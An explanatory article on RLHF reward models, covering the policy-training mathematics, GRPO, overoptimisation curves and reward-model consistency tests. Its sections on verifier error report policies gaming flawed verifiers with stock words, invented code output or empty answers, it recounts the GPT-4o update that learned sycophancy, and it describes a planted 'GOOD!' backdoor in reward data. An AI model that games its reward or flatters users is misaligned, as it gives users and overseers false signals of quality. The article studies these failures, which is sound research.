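# Inconsistent reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their effect on the trained policy

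## Reward models and the policies trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual procedure follows the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. Having people judge every response generated during training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score the responses instead.

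The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

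Researchers call the language model in that last step the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The reference policy is the same model before that step. During this training, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's scores, so the consistency of those scores matters. A reward model may give the same score when the question has changed, or a different score when only the phrasing has changed.

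### One prompt and two responses

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. When asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The rater correctly preferred GPT-4's response, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018.

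The training data contains only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, with no score or reason. The losing response is wrong, but it is also only two words long and lacks the winner's advice to check. It is impossible to tell from one comparison which of these differences mattered, and a reward model could fit the choice by rewarding correctness, length or advice to check. Developers accept such limited data because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and because comparisons add up quickly. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

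To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for that number, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from a statistics paper of 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

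$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. That means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

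where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 2 and the Zuma response a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose the Ramaphosa response. The rater did choose it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% preference and a gap of 3 to a 95% preference. Training widens the gap, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and only 0.05 at a gap of 3. Pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore have little influence on it.

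### The constant that the loss leaves free

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Now add to every score a constant $C(x)$ that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The difference becomes

$$\big(r(x, y_1) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + C(x)\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

and the constant has gone. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% and the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. Another prompt can have another constant, and no comparison in the data will object. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason.

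The preference data determine the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, but not how scores compare across prompts. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another, because the loss doesn't constrain the constant offset added to every score for a given prompt. These offsets are unlikely to be random, since one network produces all the scores and similar prompts probably get similar offsets. But they still affect any test that compares a response's score under one instruction with its score under another.

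The free constant also makes it harder to combine several reward models. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, the lowest or median of their scores depends as much on the offsets as on the response. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to $(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))^2$, which pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses ("correct", "toxic") have no free constant, because each label constrains one score directly.

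### From scores to a policy

The obvious goal for the policy would be the highest average score. Developers almost always add a cost for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response. If the penalty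 is too weak, training can keep raising the score while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The two terms combine into the logarithm of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, and dividing this denominator by $Z(x)$ gives $\pi^*$. The average therefore equals the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend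 on the policy. A divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

If the two responses in the South African example were the only ones possible, and the reference policy gave the Zuma response 80% of the time, the score gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the Ramaphosa response by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the Ramaphosa response's share would rise from 20% to 40%, and with β at 0.5, to 65%. With β at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use for their own training method, the multiplier would be about 22,000, and the policy would almost never give the Zuma response, even though the reward model's preference for the Ramaphosa response is only 73%.

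The free constant does not change the ideal policy. Adding $C(x)$ to the scores multiplies every product and their sum $Z(x)$ by $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, so this factor cancels. The ideal policy therefore depends on the reward model only through the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for any source of reward, and notes that the usual training algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective above. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves towards, but a given run may stop well short of it.

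### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, not the size of the gaps between them. A larger n means more optimisation, much as a smaller β does. The divergence from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for n = 16. The drawback is that the model must write n responses for every one that a user sees.

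Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early large RLHF systems. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect from any point in a response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It also clips each update so that one batch of responses cannot change the policy much. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so PPO requires a lot of memory and compute. The value model also has to learn the free constant of each prompt.

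Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, 64 in the paper's main experiment. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The KL penalty is a separate term. Subtracting the average removes the free constant exactly, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. In a group of two, for example, scores of 1 and 2 become −1 and +1, as do scores of 101 and 102, or of 1.0 and 1.1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same procedure for a general-purpose model.

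All of these methods need a reward, but it often no longer comes from a model fitted to human comparisons. It may come from a judge model, which is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate responses. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt with instructions to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Because such verdicts cost less than human labels, developers use them to train a reward model or feed them directly to the training algorithm. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can often supply the reward instead. Liu and colleagues point out that such a checker does not measure tone, safety or general helpfulness, and developers still rely on reward models and judges for those.

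### Four faults

A reward model or judge model can go wrong in ways that show up when someone sets several of its outputs side by side. With the South African prompt, they look like this:

- It misses a change of meaning. The prompt now asks who was president in 2010, which makes "Jacob Zuma" the right answer, yet the reward model still scores the Ramaphosa response higher.
- It reacts to mere wording. Someone rephrases both responses without altering what they assert, and the ranking flips.
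- It contradicts its own comparisons. A judge model picks response A over B, B over C, and then C over A.
- It disagrees with another reward model. Two models learned from the same comparisons and predict new human choices equally well, but they put different responses on top.

A reward model that gives each response one fixed score cannot produce a preference cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because scores can always be ranked. Cycles come from models that compare two responses directly, such as judge models. Human comparisons can also contain cycles, in which case no set of scores will reproduce the data.

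Disagreement differs from inconsistency because two reward models can disagree even when each is consistent on its own. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such disagreement to underspecification, meaning that the training data fit more than one reward model. In the original comparison, for example, a model that had learned to favour correct names and one that had learned to favour full sentences would both rank the Ramaphosa response first. But they would score a fluent paragraph about the wrong president differently.

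These four faults are different from inaccuracy. A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that people chose or, more strictly, to the response that really is better. Suppose the raters' knowledge of South African politics stopped in 2017. A reward model trained on their choices could score the Zuma response higher under every phrasing of the question, handle the 2010 version correctly, never produce a cycle, and rank responses the same way as every other model trained on the same choices. It would have none of the four faults but would still give the higher score to the wrong answer about who the president is.

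Inconsistency does imply inaccuracy. If a rewording doesn't change which response is better but flips the ranking, one of the two rankings must be mistaken, and an observer can know this without knowing which. As long as there is a right order, there must also be a mistake when rankings form a cycle or when two reward models rank a pair in opposite orders. These faults are easier to look for than inaccuracy because nobody has to collect new human choices, but someone must still check that the rewording preserved the meaning, or that the altered question calls for a different answer. The right order is also an idealisation. As Liu and colleagues stress, the Bradley–Terry model treats all raters as having the same preferences, but real raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

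## How policy training turns reward errors into behaviour

The formula for the ideal policy makes it possible to calculate how much an error in the scores changes what the policy writes. Take two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt, and divide the ideal policy's probability for one by its probability for the other. The sum $Z(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y) - r(x, y')}{\beta}$$

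The left side is the log-odds of $y$ against $y'$. Now suppose developers train two policies from the same reference policy with the same β, one on reward model $r_1$ and the other on $r_2$. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gaps that the two models put between the scores of $y$ and $y'$. Subtracting one policy's equation from the other's removes the reference policy too:

$$\log\frac{\pi_2^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_2^*(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_1^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_1^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{g_2 - g_1}{\beta}$$

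The two policies' log-odds for a pair of responses differ by the difference between the reward models' score gaps, divided by β. If β is 0.1 and the gaps differ by 0.5, the policies' odds differ by a factor of 148. The reference policy's probabilities cancel out, so an error on a response it almost never writes changes the odds by the same factor as an error on a common one.

### Three responses and two reward models

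In an invented example, the reference policy responds to a prompt with A with probability 0.50, B with probability 0.49 and C with probability 0.01. Reward model 1 scores them 1, 0 and −1. Reward model 2 gives A and B the same scores but gives C a 3. The models rank 96% of pairs of distinct responses drawn from the reference policy the same way, because only 4% of those pairs contain C. But C scores two points below A under model 1 and two points above A under model 2, so the log-odds of C against A differ by 4/β between the two resulting policies.

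| β | C's share, policy trained on model 1 | C's share, policy trained on model 2 | Average model 2 score, policy trained on model 2 | Average model 1 score, policy trained on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | below 0.001% | 98% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

Suppose model 1's scores measure real quality. The quality of the policy trained on model 2 first rises from 0.49 to 0.57, because the policy writes A more often and B less. Quality then falls far below its starting point as the policy comes to write mostly C. Model 2's score rises throughout, so developers who watched only that score would think training was going well.

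Best-of-n sampling can only return a response that the reference policy generates. C appears at least once in 16 draws 15% of the time, and in 64 draws 47% of the time. Best-of-n with model 2 returns C whenever it appears, and would do the same if C's score were 1.1 instead of 3. With a KL penalty, the size of the error matters a great deal. At β = 0.25, a score of 1.1 would have given C a share of only 3%.

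A policy in training also has to write C before it can receive a reward for it. If C had a probability of one in a million, a real training run might never sample it, in which case the formula would overstate the harm.

### Fixed error and redrawn error

Model 2's error is fixed, because the model gives C a 3 every time. An ordinary reward model computes the same score whenever it is given the same prompt and response, so all of its errors are fixed. A judge model that samples its verdict may approve a response once and reject it the next time. The gap between its average verdict on a response and the right verdict is fixed, but the variation around that average changes each time the model scores the response.

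Policy training treats these parts very differently. For each response it draws, a simple policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\big(r(x, y) + \varepsilon\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the correct reward, ε is the error and the gradient is the direction that makes the response more probable. If ε is redrawn each time and averages zero for every response, its average contribution to the update is also zero. It only adds variance, which a larger batch reduces. If ε is a fixed function $e(x, y)$ of the prompt and response, its average contribution is the gradient of the policy's average error. Training then increases the error just as it increases quality, and the ideal policy's probability for each response gains an extra factor of $\exp(e(x, y)/\beta)$. Best-of-n sampling offers less protection against redrawn error,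 because it scores each response once and keeps whichever one was lucky.

Most experiments on this distinction come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier (a checking program or a judge model) gives each response a 1 or a 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier error and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

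A verifier that makes purely random mistakes accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones. A right answer then receives an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one receives $\rho^+$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6. In the log-odds formula, this is equivalent to dividing β by J, so a β of 0.1 would act like a β of 0.17. Random mistakes therefore act like a stronger KL penalty, and the policy still moves towards right answers, but less far.

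*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J while J is positive, that the policy drifts without improving when J is zero, and that it gets worse when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation supported this, although accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones at the same J. In another study they cover, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained without flips. Each flip applied to a whole question rather than being redrawn for each response, but the flips followed no pattern that the policy could use, and in practice they behaved much like random noise.

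Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and patterned errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and corrupted the verifier in various ways. Moderate random error delayed training but had little effect on the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers that used a particular mathematical notation also only delayed training, because the policy learned to avoid the notation and then kept improving.

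The results were much worse when the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin its answers with it and received full reward whether or not the sum was right. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had started writing Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

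In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on how often the policy used the word at the start of training and how much of an advantage the word gave a response. These correspond to C's 1% probability and its inflated score in the invented example. The policies did not exploit a word that the verifier rewarded only half the time. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Complete collapse occurred even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, because its error rate grew as the policy learned to use the word.

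Judge models can have errors like these without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a judge that tended to approve stock openings to reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

Researchers disagree about how harmless random error is. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives a proof that random corruption makes GRPO converge to a strictly worse policy, as one would expect if the corruption weakens the reward while the KL penalty stays the same. Gupta and Joshi also cite Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4. The formula for J is therefore a poor guide for some models.

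*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier experiments seemed reassuring partly because some of their supposedly wrong labels were right, and that random flips are a bad model of real verifiers, which mostly apply fixed rules. This is a strong argument against assuming that a given verifier's errors are harmless. It is consistent with the distinction between fixed and redrawn error, because it says that real errors are mostly fixed.

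### How GRPO enlarges small differences

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, shows what GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does to a near-tie. Suppose seven of eight responses get the same reward and the eighth gets slightly more, by an amount δ. The standard deviation is δ/√8, so δ cancels. The eighth response gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35, as if the eighth were right and the rest were wrong. A lead of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a lead of 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

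GRPO rescales the scores in every group to the same variance, which is a problem when the scores contain noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the response's true quality plus noise. The less the responses in a group differ in quality, the larger the share of the variance that comes from noise. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.02, noise accounts for 96%, and GRPO still makes a full-sized update.

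Groups tend to get closer to this second situation as training goes on. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observe that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, especially late in training, when the policy's responses have become more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting noise in the update for a prompt. This bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles the bound.

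Verdicts of 1 or 0 cannot be arbitrarily close together, so a group of eight with at least one of each has a standard deviation of at least 0.35. Random mistakes can still do harm. If all eight responses are right and the verifier wrongly rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.47. If the verifier wrongly rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This may explain why, in Gupta and Joshi's review, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the best reward within 2 points of the clean run.

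Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges fixed errors. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of any response that contains a certain phrase. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds for those responses rise by only about 10%. But whenever the responses in a group differ in score only because of the phrase, GRPO makes a full-sized update towards it. GRPO doesn't divide its KL penalty, so dividing a prompt's rewards by a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same effect as cutting β to a twentieth of its value, for as long as the standard deviation stays at 0.05.

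One remedy is to drop the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* found that this improved results when rewards were noisy and took many values, but made little difference when they were sparse and accurate. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all rewards are identical, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). This doesn't help with groups whose rewards are almost identical.

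### Overoptimisation curves

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of how response quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

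They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how fast they diminish. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = \exp(a'/b' - 1)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. At n = 60,000 the divergence is about 10, which would be enough for a policy to always give a response that the initial policy wrote only once in 22,000 attempts.

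Larger proxies gave higher peaks in the gold score and slower declines afterwards. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. More surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result might depend on their training settings.

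Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and that the gold score and the error are both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then raises the gold score and the error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, the errors must have had some other pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length well past the point where it helps. The error on response C in the invented example is of this type, because the response is rare in the comparisons and its score is badly wrong.

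Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

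$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. A policy with a divergence of $K$ can concentrate on responses with a probability of about $e^{-K}$, and M comparisons contain at most 2M responses. Once K is well above log M, the policy can reach responses about which the data contain very little information.

The peak gold scores closely followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$, both for best-of-n and for a version of the ideal policy computed by reweighting the sampled responses. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Either way, the returns on data diminish quickly. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The trend held even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. That noise was random, however, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human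 preferences and with actual policy training to future work. They also note that an earlier study found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### From a shift in labels to a shift in behaviour

When a gold model supplies the labels, its score is correct by definition, but real labels come from people, whose choices may contain errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider how stressful working conditions might change which responses raters prefer. They suggest, for instance, that raters under sustained strain might come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, since the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and nobody has shown that strain alters preference labels. But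 they also calculate how a small bias carries through every stage of RLHF, and that calculation applies to any bias that many raters share.

Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response over a plain one. If the other raters are evenly split, the overall preference for the validating response is 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly will put a gap of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, between the two scores, where without the strain there would be none. The ideal policy's odds then change by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is 1.13 when β is 1 and 3.3 when β is 0.1. In the second case, if the reference policy wrote the two responses equally often, the trained policy would choose the validating one 77% of the time, a shift of 27 points in behaviour from a shift of 3 points in the labels.

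The distinction between redrawn and fixed error applies to raters too. If moods varied independently between raters and from day to day, and favoured no particular direction, their effects would mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but a bias that raters share would remain however many labels developers collected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work for the same vendor under similar conditions may give correlated labels. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias but makes it harder to measure accurately.

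The amplification could be smaller than the calculation suggests, because a real reward model scores many kinds of response with the same parameters and will not fit any one pair exactly, and a real policy may not reach the ideal one. It could also be larger across a whole conversation if the same small preference affects many of the responses.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention a similar bias for which there is better evidence. Earlier research found that people tend to prefer responses that match their own views, which rewards a policy for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, for this reason. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to roll it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each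 week.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. For this update it had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It had also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

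Adding a useful signal could do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 70% and user ratings 30%, the candid response scores 0.25 points higher overall, but with equal weights the flattering one does. At β = 0.1, training on the first combination multiplies the odds of the candid response over the flattering one by about 12, and training on the second divides them by about 12. User ratings may still be informative about most other responses.

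OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be. It shows more clearly why OpenAI missed the problem. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and its pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. In such trials, OpenAI looks at usage patterns, side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn users' approval would probably do well on these measures, even if it had learned to earn that approval through flattery.

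## Does the score change when the instruction changes?

Changing one word of a question can change the right answer. If a reward model still scores the old answer highest, it rewards the policy for answering the old question. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens and trained two policies to see whether it affects their responses.

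### Contrast Instructions

The Contrast Instructions test consists of pairs of instructions (prompts) that look alike but need different responses. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

Shen and colleagues built the pairs automatically from four datasets in which people had ranked responses: StackExchange (answers to questions), WMT (translations), RealSumm (summaries) and Twitter (paraphrases of tweets). They used SimCSE, a model that represents a text as a vector, and kept pairs of instructions whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The lower limit makes the instructions hard to tell apart, and the upper limit should exclude pairs that mean the same thing.

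Write $x^A$ and $x^B$ for the two instructions, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ for their preferred responses. Over N such pairs, the two measures are

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i^A, y_i^A) > r(x_i^A, y_i^B)\big]$$

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i^A, y_i^A) > r(x_i^B, y_i^A)\big]$$

where the bold 1 counts one if the inequality holds and zero if it doesn't. Response consistency, $C_{\text{res}}$, keeps the instruction and swaps the response. It is the share of cases in which the subtractive question, for example, gives "cyan, magenta and yellow" a higher score than "red, green and blue". Instruction consistency, $C_{\text{ins}}$, keeps the response and swaps the instruction. Guessing would give 50% on either measure.

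The test assumes that an instruction's own response is always the better one, but sometimes another response is just as good. In the example from the Twitter data, both tweets say that EJ Manuel is the first quarterback picked in the draft, and either paraphrase would work for either tweet. Such cases seem uncommon, because annotators who could use search engines and translation software agreed with the intended answers about 96% of the time on both measures.

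### Close to chance

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from the language model LLaMA-7B, using one dataset at a time and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. On ordinary test comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, these models picked the preferred response 75.6% of the time. On Contrast Instructions, they averaged 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency.

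Humans scored 82.8% and 81.7%. These figures come from three of the authors, who judged 100 randomly chosen items without search tools and took a majority vote. People who designed a test are not typical test-takers, but the gap between their scores and the reward models' is too large for that to explain it. GPT-4 reached 95.5% and 96.0%, but its prompt told it to consider how relevant each response was to the instruction, and the reward models received no such guidance.

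A reward model that almost ignored the instruction would get results much like these. It would usually rank the two colour responses the same way under both questions, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other. Each response's score would also barely change between the questions, so which question gave it the higher score would be largely a matter of chance. The model could still do well on ordinary comparisons by giving higher scores to responses that are generally well written. The most surprising result is for RealSumm, where response consistency was only 47.7%, even though one pair consists of an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm and an article about a couple's fertility treatment.

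Larger models did slightly better on ordinary comparisons but hardly any better on this test. A reward model built on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.4% on ordinary comparisons, 51.8% on response consistency and 51.2% on instruction consistency. Training one LLaMA-7B model on all four datasets together didn't help either.

Ordinary accuracy also failed to reveal a fault that Shen and colleagues planted. They put the word "GOOD!" in front of some responses in 1% of the training data and marked those responses as preferred. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of test cases on the resulting LLaMA-7B reward models, while their accuracy on clean comparisons dropped only from 75.3% to 74.6%. An attacker would need access to the training data, which Shen and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

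### Three ways to raise consistency

ConvexDA changes the training data. For each comparison, a program makes five altered versions of the two responses by replacing words with synonyms. SimCSE turns the original and altered responses into vectors of 768 numbers, and principal component analysis reduces each vector to two numbers, so that each version becomes a point on a plane. ConvexDA picks a version at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and trains on it in place of the original. This aims to get most of the benefit of varied wording without enlarging the dataset.

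Shen and colleagues say ConvexDA adds no training overhead, but their chart for the translation data shows that training with it took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. Using all five versions took 1.89 times as long and gave almost the same response consistency, 60.0% compared with 59.9%.

RewardFusion leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers use it. Before scoring an instruction and response, it searches the training data for combinations with a SimCSE similarity above 0.95. It then averages their scores with the original score, weighting each by its similarity:

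$$r_{\text{fusion}}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z'} \text{sim}(z', z)\, r(z')}{\sum_{z'} \text{sim}(z', z)}$$

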